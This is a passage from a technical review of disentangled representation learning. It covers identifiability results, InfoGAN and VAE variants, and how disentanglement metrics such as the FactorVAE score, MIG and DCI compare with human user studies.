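Each column of $J$ contains the rates at which the pixels change when one factor changes. The equation requires every factor to change the image at the same overall rate and the effects of different factors to be orthogonal, meaning that multiplying two factors' changes at each pixel and adding the products gives zero. The theorem also allows factors that meet this condition only after being rescaled or linearly mixed.

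The method first uses an algorithm called Hessian Eigenmaps, which finds each image's nearest neighbours and the main directions of change among them, then joins these local descriptions into one map. With unlimited data and local isometry, this map recovers the factors up to a linear mixture. Linear independent component analysis then separates the mixture, provided the factors are independent and their distributions differ enough from a bell curve.

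Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic images generated by a GAN called StyleGAN2. Each set varied two properties, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. The method succeeded on all eight sets. For one set of cats, the recovered variables had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for one autoencoder, though the team did not claim to have tuned the autoencoders exhaustively. They built the images from directions in StyleGAN2 that already had recognisable meanings, so the test shows that the method can recover such factors when they exist.

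Real images are unlikely to satisfy local isometry exactly. According to *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, a process that is close to a local isometry still determines the latent variables up to a linear transformation and small errors. A harder problem is that the variables satisfying the geometric condition may not be the ones people have names for.

Simon and colleagues proved identifiability under a weaker condition. The effects of different factors must be orthogonal, but one factor may change the image much more than another. The proof also excludes certain effects that appear only when several factors change together. If the factors are independent and at most one follows a bell curve, the images determine them up to order and rescaling. If the factors are dependent, the same result holds as long as every combination of their values can occur. For example, altitude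 and temperature are correlated, but high altitude can occur with high temperature, as in a heated room on a mountain.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models with and without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but the penalty greatly improved recovery of the factors, often making it nearly perfect. Because the data were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, the results confirm the theory but don't show how often natural images meet those assumptions.

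Simon and colleagues go further and argue that orthogonal effects are part of what makes something a concept. InfoGAN's own codes give a reason for doubt. If $I$ is the image of an upright digit, and $x$ and $y$ are measured from its centre, slanting the digit changes each pixel in proportion to $y\,\partial I/\partial x$, and widening it changes each pixel in proportion to $x\,\partial I/\partial x$. The two effects are orthogonal only if

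$$\sum_{\text{pixels}} x\,y\,\Big(\frac{\partial I}{\partial x}\Big)^2 = 0$$

Changes in slant and width are orthogonal in pixels for a symmetrical 0 or 8, because the contributions from the left and right halves cancel. They generally aren't orthogonal for a 7, whose stem runs from top right to bottom left. People can easily separate slant from width in a 7, so orthogonality in pixels is too strict a definition of a concept. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats this orthogonality as one of several properties of a generator that can make the latent variables identifiable.

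InfoGAN meets some of these conditions by design.

| Condition | Does InfoGAN meet it? |
|---|---|
| Independent continuous variables, at most one following a bell curve | Yes, for the continuous codes |
| Every combination of values can occur | Yes, for the codes |
| The image determines all the latent variables | Training rewards this for the codes but not for the noise |
| Local isometry or orthogonal effects | The objective does not require either |
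| An observed auxiliary variable | No |

InfoGAN's uniform codes satisfy part of what several of these theorems require, but the designer chose those codes, and the factors in the data may behave differently. In the experiment by Castro and colleagues, for example, thicker digits tended to be taller. None of the theorems therefore guarantees that InfoGAN will find the right continuous factors.

### Supplying some of the factors

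Scientists often know some of the factors behind their data but not all of them. Astronomers may have estimates of a galaxy's distance and stellar mass, for example, although these do not fully determine its appearance. Ganguli and colleagues designed a VAE for such cases. If $u_1, \dots, u_d$ are the known factors for an image, the prior for its latent variables is

$$z_j \sim N(u_j, 1/n) \;\text{ for } j \leq d, \qquad z_j \sim N(0,1) \;\text{ for } j > d$$

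where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, each of the first $d$ variables has a standard deviation of only 0.01 around the known value, so the prior strongly ties it to that factor. Extra penalties discourage each of these variables from carrying information about the other known factors, and discourage the remaining variables from carrying information about any of them. The remaining variables may stay entangled with each other, which helps the model to reconstruct the data accurately.

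Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, did something similar with brain recordings from two macaques looking at pictures of objects. They trained a VAE to divide the neural activity into groups of latent variables. They used labels for the object's rotation and category to guide some of the groups and left the others unlabelled. To see what a group represented, they changed its values slightly and used an image generator to alter the original picture, steering the result towards high mutual information with the changed values.

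Wang and colleagues reported groups that corresponded to pose, to differences between categories and to details within a category. Mutual information helped to show what the groups meant, but the labels already specified pose and category. The details within a category are more informative about unsupervised learning because the labels did not specify them.

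## How is the match between codes and concepts measured?

Latent traversals are a poor way to compare methods. As Kim and Mnih pointed out in *Disentangling by Factorising*, a fair comparison would need traversals from many starting images, training runs and stages of training, and someone would still have to judge them all by eye. Researchers therefore usually test their methods on computer-drawn images, whose factors are all known, and calculate a score.

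dSprites is the best-known set of this kind. It has 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a single shape. There are 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Multiplying these numbers gives 737,280, so every combination occurs exactly once. 3D Shapes has 480,000 colour images of an object in a room, with 4 shapes, 8 sizes, 15 orientations, and 10 colours each for the floor, the wall and the object. Locatello and colleagues made harder versions of dSprites by colouring the shapes at random, adding noise to the background, or filling it with patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

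Because every combination of factor values occurs equally often, the factors are independent, and a researcher can hold any one fixed while varying the rest. This is rarely possible with photographs, so Kim and Mnih had to judge their CelebA results from traversals.

### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih's own score tests whether fixing one factor also keeps one code nearly fixed. The calculation has five steps.

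1. Choose a factor, such as size, and draw a batch of images that share one size but differ at random in everything else.
2. Turn the images into codes with the model's encoder. InfoGAN has no separate encoder, so its recognition network does this.
3. Divide each code by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, so that codes with a wide range are not at a disadvantage.
4. Find the code that varies least within the batch. This counts as one vote linking that code to size.
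5. Repeat with many batches and all the factors, then assign each code to the factor that gave it the most votes.

The score is the proportion of votes that fit these assignments. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.2 when there are five equally common factors.

This score corrects a flaw in an earlier one, published with the β-VAE in 2016, which trained a linear classifier to guess the fixed factor from the differences between images. That classifier could get a perfect score even when the codes missed a factor. Suppose a model has codes for horizontal position, vertical position and size, but none for orientation. The classifier can learn that orientation is the fixed factor whenever all three codes vary. Kim and Mnih found a β-VAE that ignored orientation and still scored 100%. With their score, the votes from batches that share an orientation would go to the position and size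 codes, which are already matched to other factors, so a model with only those three codes would score 0.75 on the four factors.

### The mutual information gap

InfoGAN's training rewards mutual information between a code and the image. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) instead measures mutual information between a code and a factor on the designer's list. This can be zero even when the code can be recovered perfectly from the image, as with the code for (digit + slant) mod 10.

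As *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) sets out, the calculation starts with a table of the mutual information between every code and every factor. For each factor $v_k$, let $c_{(1)}$ be the code with the most information about it and $c_{(2)}$ the code with the second most. The mutual information gap, or MIG, is

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(c_{(1)};v_k) - I(c_{(2)};v_k)}{H(v_k)}$$

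where $K$ is the number of factors. Take three equally common shapes, whose entropy is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. If the best code carries 0.9 nats about the shape and the second best carries 0.3, the gap for shape is $0.6/1.10 \approx 0.55$. If both carried 0.9, it would be 0. Using the gap rather than the best code's information alone penalises a model that spreads a factor over several codes.

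But the gap does not shrink just because a code carries several factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data, one code can absorb all the factors and the MIG can still be high. For example, six images might show three shapes, each in two sizes, and a single code might have a different value for each image. That code determines both shape and size, and no other code carries any information, so the MIG is a perfect 1 even though no code stands for shape alone.

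### The DCI scores

In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). All three start from predictors trained to recover the factors from the codes. Each predictor shows how important each code was for each factor. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), for example, uses decision trees trained on 10,000 images as the predictors.

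For disentanglement, let $p_{ij}$ be the share of code $i$'s importance that belongs to factor $j$, out of $M$ factors. The code's score is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij}$$

which is 1 if the code matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With five factors, a code with 80% of its importance in shape and 20% in size scores about 0.69. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important codes. Completeness applies the same calculation in the other direction, asking whether each factor depends on only one code. Informativeness is how accurately the codes together predict the factors.

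The table shows how the scores treat four simple ways of storing two factors.

| How the codes store two factors | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for each factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical codes for each factor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A single code that determines both factors | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two codes that each mix both factors equally | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three scores are high for the ideal case and lower for the equal mixture. They differ on the two cases in between, so a high score on one may mean something different from a high score on another.

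### How far do the scores agree?

Locatello and colleagues calculated six scores for more than 12,000 VAE-type models on seven datasets and compared the resulting rankings. Five of the six scores agreed strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. The exception was modularity, which measures whether each code depends on at most one factor. The two pairs that agreed most closely were the FactorVAE score and its 2016 predecessor, and the MIG and DCI disentanglement.

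Even closely related scores can differ considerably. When Kim and Mnih compared their score with its predecessor, the rank correlation was 0.444 and Kendall's coefficient was 0.310. Ignoring ties, a Kendall's coefficient of 0.310 means that the two scores put about 66% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

A larger follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), traced the disagreements to differences in how the scores define disentanglement and how they estimate the relation between codes and factors.

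*From Core to Detail* (2026) gives a clear example of the first cause. One of its models spread each colour in 3D Shapes evenly over two codes. It scored below three VAEs on MIG because the second-best code was nearly as informative as the best. But it ranked first on DCI disentanglement, with 0.52 against 0.42 for a strong rival, and roughly matched the best VAE on the FactorVAE score. The low MIG seems unfair here, because hues form a circle, which cannot be mapped onto a single line without a break, so two codes are a reasonable way to store a hue.

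Which model ranks best can also depend on the score. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), one model had the best DCI and FactorVAE scores on 3D Shapes, while another had the best MIG. This pattern of agreement between scores differs from the one Locatello and colleagues found, but three training runs per model are too few to conclude much from the difference.

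Some newer scores don't require each factor to line up with a single code. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) first estimates the direction in the space of codes that corresponds to each factor, then calculates versions of the FactorVAE score and MIG along those directions. A model that has separated the factors can therefore score well even if their directions are at an angle to its axes. This is a sensible correction for testing whether the information is there in a usable form. But the generator that mixed slant and thickness could also score very well, even though neither of its inputs means anything by itself.

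None of these scores has replaced the others. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a standard metric, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) reports both the FactorVAE score and DCI.

### The designer's list

All these scores compare the codes with factors that the dataset's designer chose. A high score means the codes match those factors, which may or may not be the ones people would use to describe the images.

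dSprites records position as horizontal and vertical coordinates. A model might instead use one code for distance from the centre and another for direction. People can name both, and together they locate the shape just as well, but each would be scored as a mixture of horizontal and vertical position. dSprites also records orientation as a number from 0 to 360 degrees, although a shape looks almost the same at both ends.

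A code for a factor missing from the list, such as InfoGAN's code for the width of a face, adds nothing to the score. This matters because people often use unsupervised methods to find factors that nobody has listed.

Kim and Mnih acknowledged a further simplification in their definition of disentanglement, which does not allow for factors that are correlated or form a hierarchy. Many human concepts are correlated, such as height and weight, and many form hierarchies, such as sparrow and bird.

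### Asking people to use the codes

A more direct test is to have people use the codes to reproduce an image. Ross, Chen and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. A participant sees a target image and a second image, with a slider for each continuous code and a row of buttons for each discrete one. Moving a slider changes the second image immediately, and a percentage shows how closely it matches the target. The task is to reach 90% on synthetic data or 75% on MNIST. Participants who are still stuck after trying for 30 or 45 seconds may skip to the next target.

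People who understand the codes should know which slider to move and in which direction. But participants can also succeed without understanding the codes, by moving sliders one after another and watching the percentage, as some said they did. The completion rate therefore reflects both understanding and some trial and error.

Ross and colleagues first checked the task on dSprites and Sinelines, two datasets with known factors. Each curve in Sinelines combines a straight line with a wave. Fifteen people recruited online worked with each dataset, and each person tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE, and a generator whose inputs were the true factors.

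| Data and model | DCI disentanglement | MIG | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

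The automatic scores rank the models in the same order as the completion rates, but this is weak evidence for the scores. Each dataset has just three models, and Ross and colleagues picked the autoencoder and the true factors because they expected them to be at opposite extremes, so only a very bad score would get the order wrong.

The metrics and people's results agree less well on the sizes of the differences. The VAEs score barely higher than the autoencoders on MIG, but people matched far more targets with the VAEs. Both VAEs have a DCI score of 0.40, but people found the Sinelines VAE about as easy as the true factors and the dSprites VAE nearly as hard as the autoencoder. Comments from a small pilot study suggest why. The Sinelines VAE had separate codes for the line's slope and height, which one participant worked out quickly. In the dSprites VAE, two codes moved the shape diagonally,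 which another participant found confusing.

Even when people were given the true factors, which get perfect automatic scores, they failed to match a quarter of the dSprites targets, perhaps partly because a small shape is hard to line up in the time allowed. A score of 75% on this task is therefore better read as close to the practical maximum than as a sign that people only partly understood the factors.

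### Can people learn a code from a traversal?

Ross and colleagues also tested a simpler task that resembles the way papers usually present their results. Participants saw pictures showing the effect of one code, either as traversals or as groups of examples with low, medium and high values. They then had to say whether that code was low, medium or high in a new image.

This task hardly distinguished the models. With dSprites traversals, people were right 60% of the time for the true factors and 56% for the autoencoder, where guessing would give 33%. With groups of Sinelines examples, they did better on the autoencoder (81%) than on the true factors (65%). Participants in the pilot said they just looked for the most similar picture, without trying to work out what the code did.

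The layout of a traversal also mattered. People struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row of pictures, but were almost always right about vertical position. These results are a reason for caution about any claim that rests on printed traversals, including InfoGAN's original ones, because a reader can feel that a row of images makes sense without having learned what the code means.

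### InfoGAN in the user study

The MNIST part of the study did include InfoGAN, as one of five models with five codes each. Fifteen people tried each model, with seven targets per person. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with a penalty for statistical dependence between codes. The semi-supervised version also used digit labels in training, so that one discrete code would represent the digit.

| Model | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
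|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% | 3.4 |

InfoGAN's completion rate was in the middle, but people rated it about as difficult as the autoencoder, and their average error during each attempt was higher than with any of the other four models. Its 13-point lead over the autoencoder in completion rate is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. This evidence supports Ross and colleagues' description of InfoGAN's results as closer to the autoencoder's than to the best model's.

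The comparison has some problems. InfoGAN's targets and slider ranges came from its prior, while those of the other models came from the codes of real test digits. Several participants never touched the buttons for the discrete code in InfoGAN or the semi-supervised model, perhaps because the practice questions had no such buttons. Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no targets at all, which removed a third of participants overall. This probably favoured the harder models most, since it removed the people who had failed completely with them. Eight of the ten people in a separate think-aloud study complained that the percentage did not reflect how similar two digits looked.

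That think-aloud study would have been the best test of whether people could name InfoGAN's codes, but it covered only the autoencoder and two versions of the β-TCVAE. All the participants could label at least one code in each β-TCVAE, but only 20% could do so for the autoencoder. For the semi-supervised β-TCVAE, they agreed that the discrete code represented the digit. They described one of its continuous codes in different words that recognisably expressed one idea, including "rotate", "Rotation" and "LR Skew".

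Conversely, one participant felt they understood some codes of the unsupervised β-TCVAE but couldn't describe them, explaining that "there's not an agreed upon word for it". A test that counts only names would miss such a match. With the semi-supervised model, participants' agreement that they understood many of the codes fell from 3.6 out of 5 when there were five codes to 2.4 when there were ten.

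MNIST has no complete list of factors, so Ross and colleagues could not calculate DCI or MIG for these models. Their study therefore provides no evidence about whether InfoGAN's automatic scores agree with how well people understand its codes.

### Comparing codes with human similarity judgements

People can also judge how alike two things are without naming what they have in common. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces builds on such judgements. It represents things as points in a space with dimensions such as hue, pitch or temperature, where things that people find similar are close together. A property such as "red" is a convex region, so anything between two red points is also red. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several spaces, including red in the colour space and round in the shape space.

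Colour has well-established dimensions but shape does not. In *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017) proposed using InfoGAN's codes as the missing dimensions. They argued that the codes tend to be interpretable, that small changes in a code should produce similar images, and that points between two codes tend to produce images in between. They ran no experiment to test the proposal, and none of their three reasons involves human similarity judgements.

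InfoGAN's uniform codes also pose a difficulty for the idea. If a code tracks slant perfectly and the generated digits match the real ones, equal steps along the code must cover equal numbers of digits. Where many digits have nearly the same slant, a step might be barely visible, while a step of the same length near the end of the range could tilt the digit a lot. The code would order the digits correctly, but its distances would reflect how common each slant is rather than how different the digits look.

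A year later, Bechberger and Kypridemou (2018) wrote in *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* that the dimensions found by InfoGAN and β-VAE "cannot claim any psychological validity". They suggested starting from human ratings and using multidimensional scaling to arrange the rated images as points, with distances that reflect the ratings. This method cannot place a new image, but a neural network could learn to do so. One proposed design was an InfoGAN whose recognition network would also have to reproduce the coordinates derived from human ratings.

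They did not build it, but their feasibility study used a network already trained on labelled photographs to predict the positions of 64 unfamiliar objects that people had arranged by similarity. In a four-dimensional space, the reported error was 0.18, compared with 0.46 for always guessing the centre. However, a version trained on shuffled positions, which had nothing real to learn, also appeared to beat the guess, with an error of 0.25. This is probably because the network's errors were averaged per coordinate and the baseline's was not. On the same scale, the network's errors would be about 0.36 for the correct positions and 0.49 for the shuffled ones, so it did learn something, but its advantage over the guess is much smaller than reported.

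*Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2021) used better data for shape, from an earlier study in which 62 people rated the visual similarity of 60 line drawings of everyday objects. The similarity space built from these ratings had directions for aspect ratio, curvature and orientation, the last of which resembles InfoGAN's slant code. Bechberger and Kühnberger tested how well a linear model could predict a drawing's position in the four-dimensional version of this space from a neural network's features. Features from a network trained to classify sketches explained 52% of the variation, while the best features from an autoencoder trained without labels explained 26%.

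The classifiers, which were trained with labels, had a smaller advantage over the autoencoders when Bechberger and Kühnberger compared distances directly, without fitting a linear model. The best rank correlation with human ratings was about 0.33 for the classifiers and 0.30 for the autoencoders, so neither kind of network had a space that closely resembled the human one before fitting. Bechberger and Kühnberger thought the autoencoder did worse in the linear test because it has to preserve every detail of a drawing, whereas a classifier can keep only what identifies the object. InfoGAN's few codes do not have to preserve every detail either, so the autoencoder's result does not show how well they would match human ratings. None of these three papers compares InfoGAN's codes with human similarity ratings.

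## Do changed objectives or selection among runs improve the match?

InfoGAN was scoring below VAEs soon after researchers began to measure disentanglement. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with five known factors, its published FactorVAE score was about 0.6, while the best VAE variants reached about 0.8. A plain VAE, with nothing added to encourage separate factors, scored 0.63. On the mutual information gap, InfoGAN scored 0.05 and β-TCVAE scored 0.45. Lin and colleagues collected these figures and wrote that such comparisons had led people to think GANs were inherently bad at disentangling.

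The VAE variants work by changing the penalty in the VAE objective. The β-VAE multiplies it by a number $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Locatello and colleagues point out that the penalty, averaged over the data, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Because $p(z)$ is a set of independent bell curves, the right-hand part pushes the codes towards independence. The other part is the mutual information between image and code, so the β-VAE penalises the very thing that InfoGAN rewards. The hope, as Locatello and colleagues put it in their commentary, is that the true factors are the most efficient way to compress an image, so a model with little room for information should find them. Kim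 and Mnih thought the penalty on information was neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE method, which shares its name with their score, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts only a penalty for dependence between the codes:

$$\gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

This quantity, called the total correlation, is zero when the codes are independent. InfoGAN's codes are already independent because the program draws each one separately, so the penalty may help less there. When Lin and colleagues added the penalty to their version of InfoGAN, the score fell, though they tried this in only four runs.

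Even in VAEs, a stronger penalty doesn't always make the codes less correlated. The encoder gives each image a distribution over codes. Locatello and colleagues found that as the penalty grew, codes drawn from these distributions generally became less correlated, but the distributions' means generally became more correlated. Researchers normally use the mean as the image's code.

### How much was poor training?

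Lin and colleagues responded to InfoGAN's poor scores with a more stable version, which averaged 0.82. They changed the learning rates, added spectral normalisation, and replaced the Wasserstein loss, a newer form of the adversarial loss, with the original form. They also used five continuous codes instead of the earlier implementation's four continuous codes and one discrete code.

That last change, which has little to do with stability, gave the new network exactly one code for each of the five factors in dSprites. Zhu and colleagues object to the same choice in InfoGAN-CR, the modified method that Lin and colleagues went on to propose, because researchers usually supply more codes than there are factors. The objection applies equally to the stabilised InfoGAN. Lin and colleagues also chose their training settings using scores computed from labels. Most of their competitors had done so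 too, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, but a user with unlabelled photographs could not choose settings this way.

### Guessing which code two images share

InfoGAN-CR adds a network $H$ to the stabilised InfoGAN. The program picks one of the $k$ codes at random and generates two images that share its value, drawing the other codes separately for each image. $H$ receives the two images and outputs, for each code, the probability that it is the shared one. If the shared code sets size, for example, the two shapes will be equally large but differ in position and orientation. The objective becomes

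$$\min_{G,Q,H} \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I - \alpha L_c, \qquad L_c = \mathbb{E}\big[\log H_i(x,x')\big]$$

where $i$ is the shared code, $H_i$ is the probability that $H$ gives it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The generator and $H$ both try to raise $L_c$. Lin and colleagues expected this to make each code's effect noticeable and different from the effects of the others.

The new term is similar to the old one, since $L_c + \ln k$ is also a lower bound on mutual information, in this case between the pair of images and the identity of the shared code. With five codes, its maximum is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats.

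The contrastive term has the same weakness. Suppose a generator mixes slant and width across two codes, but each image still determines both codes exactly. An ideal $H$ could recover the codes from each of the two images and see which code they share. It would always be right, so the mixed generator would get the maximum score. In theory, then, the contrastive term doesn't rule out these mixtures. If it helps, that is probably because a real network learns the comparison more easily when the shared code controls something simple, such as size.

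The contrastive term in InfoGAN-CR helps on dSprites. Across 50 runs, InfoGAN-CR had an average score of 0.88, about four standard errors above the stabilised InfoGAN. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues trained an InfoGAN for 288,000 batches, then continued with and without the contrastive term. The score jumped when they added it. Their main dSprites runs followed the same schedule, so the term was active for only the last 11% of training.

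The other scores also rose, from 0.60 to 0.71 on DCI disentanglement and from 0.22 to 0.37 on the mutual information gap. The best FactorVAE models in the same tests still scored higher on both, at 0.74 and 0.43, although InfoGAN-CR overtook them on the FactorVAE score. Heavier weights on the contrastive term appeared to reduce image quality.

How the program forms the pairs matters a good deal. Lin and colleagues tried four methods on MNIST, with eight runs each, and checked by eye whether the codes separated digit, rotation and width.

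| What the two images share | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| The noise and one code | 8 of 8 |
| One code | 6 of 8 |
| The noise and all codes except one | 5 of 8 |
| All codes except one | 2 of 8 |

A related method from 2018 used pairs that shared all codes except one, and it had no information term. It scored 0.39 on dSprites over ten runs, well below even the poorly trained InfoGAN. The different pairing might explain some of this, but Lin and colleagues also got poor results when they removed the information term from their own method. The generator collapsed, producing too little variety. A known remedy for collapse helped, but the score was still lower than they wanted. So InfoGAN-CR depends on the information term, even though that term cannot select human concepts by itself.

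### Limiting the information

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the opposite complaint in *IB-GAN*, that nothing in InfoGAN limits the information it passes on. The paper had already appeared at the AAAI conference in 2021. IB stands for information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what is useful for a task and as little else as possible.

IB-GAN puts a small encoder in front of the generator. The encoder takes the code $c$ and outputs a mean and a variance for each of ten intermediate variables, $r$. The program draws $r$ from these bell curves, the generator turns it into an image, and $Q$ tries to recover $c$ from the image. The image depends on the code only through $r$, so it cannot contain more information about the code than $r$ does:

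$$I(c;x) \;\leq\; I(c;r) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{KL}(e(r|c)\,\|\,m(r))\big]$$

Here $e(r|c)$ is the encoder's output and $m(r)$ is a fixed set of independent standard bell curves. The quantity on the right is easy to calculate, and IB-GAN penalises it while still rewarding the usual lower bound:

$$\min_{G,Q,e} \max_D \; V(D,G) - L_I + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{KL}(e(r|c)\,\|\,m(r))\big]$$

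With $\beta = 0$, the method doesn't limit the information and reduces to InfoGAN. With $\beta = 1$, the information fell almost to zero in the experiments, and the network behaved like a plain GAN. The best scores came from values between about 0.07 and 0.21.

At the best settings, IB-GAN averaged 0.80 on dSprites over ten runs, compared with 0.61 for InfoGAN, 0.40 for a plain GAN and 0.81 for FactorVAE. In an example with $\beta = 0.212$, five of the ten intermediate variables carried nearly all the information and controlled shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The other five had no visible effect. IB-GAN therefore found a suitable number of variables, which Lin and colleagues' networks did not have to do because they had only five codes. But Jeon and colleagues searched over $\beta$ and reported the value that scored highest against the labels, so this result also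 relied on labels.

IB-GAN may do better because its encoder learns a separate variance for each variable, the same feature that gives VAEs their preferred axes. Jeon and colleagues attribute the improvement to efficient coding. The penalty applies to every bit of information in $r$, so each variable should end up carrying one prominent factor.

IB-GAN produces far better images than the VAEs. Its Fréchet inception distance on CelebA was 7.4, compared with 110 to 131 for four kinds of VAE (lower is better). InfoGAN's was 9.3 and a plain GAN's was 8.4, so most of this advantage comes from using a GAN instead of a VAE. On images of chairs, IB-GAN and InfoGAN scored almost the same, 25.5 and 25.6.

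### Local and simple changes

Zhu and colleagues tried to build in two guesses about what makes a change easy to interpret. One is that the change should affect only part of the image, just as changing a person's fringe mainly affects the top of the face. Their generator learns masks made of soft-edged rectangles, and each code can alter the picture only inside its mask.

The other guess is that each code should produce a visually simple change. During training, the program generates an image, changes one code and generates a second image. $Q$ then guesses all the codes for both. With $e_i$ and $e'_i$ as the errors in its two guesses for code $i$, the loss for that code is

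$$e_i^2 + e_i'^2 \;\text{ if the code changed}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_i + e'_i)^2 \;\text{ if it did not}$$

For an unchanged code, only the average of the two guesses has to be right. If the code's value is 0.5 and the guesses are 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0, whereas errors of the same size on the changed code would give a loss of 0.02. Zhu and colleagues expected this to make the generator place easily recognised changes along each code's own axis. But a mixed generator whose codes are perfectly recoverable would also have a loss of 0, so this term favours simple codes only because of how real networks learn.

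Zhu and colleagues' method raised the FactorVAE score from InfoGAN's 0.65 to 0.84 on dSprites, and from 0.84 to 0.92 on 3D Shapes. But they left out the masks for dSprites, where including them gave a slightly lower score of 0.81. A shape in dSprites can appear almost anywhere, so a code for its position has to affect nearly the whole image. The masks suit faces, where hair and mouths stay in roughly the same place. A user would need to know something about the data to decide whether to include them.

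Lin and colleagues copied their dSprites scores for VAE and β-VAE from earlier papers, and Zhu and colleagues probably did the same.

| FactorVAE score on dSprites | Lin and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| β-VAE | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FactorVAE | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| InfoGAN | 0.59 as reported, 0.82 stabilised | 0.61 | 0.65 |
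| The team's own method | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The largest gain in the table, 0.23, comes from training InfoGAN differently. Only InfoGAN-CR used a well-trained InfoGAN as its baseline, and it gained 0.06. IB-GAN and Zhu and colleagues' method each gained about 0.19 over weaker baselines and ended up close to the stabilised InfoGAN's 0.82. Their networks differ in several ways, including the number of codes, so the new terms may still help. In IB-GAN, at least, setting $\beta$ to zero in the same network lowered the score. But we can't credit the whole difference between 0.6 and 0.8 to better objectives.

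### Recognising a good run without labels

Averages can also hide bad runs. Lin and colleagues first reported 0.90 for InfoGAN-CR, based on 12 runs. They later noticed that InfoGAN training occasionally produced a very poor model, which adding the contrastive term did not fix. They ran the experiment 50 more times and lowered the figure to 0.88. Someone who trains a single model on unlabelled data needs a way to tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

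In the largest study of this problem, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They trained six methods, each at six penalty strengths, from 50 random starting points on each of seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random starting point. The starting point mattered enough that a model with a bad setting could often outscore one with a good setting.

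The datasets consisted mainly of synthetic images with independent, evenly distributed factors, and every method used the same convolutional architecture. All of these models were also VAEs, so the percentages may not apply to InfoGAN. But InfoGAN's developers had the same problem in 2016, when they had to choose which of five runs to print.

Locatello and colleagues then looked for ways to choose a model without labels. Quantities already computed during training, such as how well a VAE reconstructs its images, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. They also chose the method and penalty strength on a dataset with labels and used the same choice elsewhere. The table gives the proportion of trials in which that choice did at least as well as a model picked at random.

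| Where the chosen setting was used | Judged by the same score | Judged by another score |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new starting point | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Another dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

Picking at random would give about 50%, so a setting that works well on dSprites is little help with a different kind of image. Even with a good setting, one still needs a way to identify which runs went well.

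This is also relevant to the scores of InfoGAN-CR and IB-GAN. Locatello and colleagues argue that a good score from some setting and some run isn't enough, because it shows that a good model exists but not how to find it. They add that if labels are available for choosing the model, one could also train on them, and the method should then be compared with supervised ones.

### Letting the models judge one another

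Another approach is to train many models and look for agreement between them. If only one solution matches the true factors, the models that find it should resemble one another. UDR (Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, 2019) feeds the same images to two models and checks whether each code in one corresponds to a single code in the other. One version measures this correspondence with Lasso, a form of linear regression, and another with Spearman's rank correlation. Locatello and colleagues mention UDR in their commentary as a direction worth exploring.

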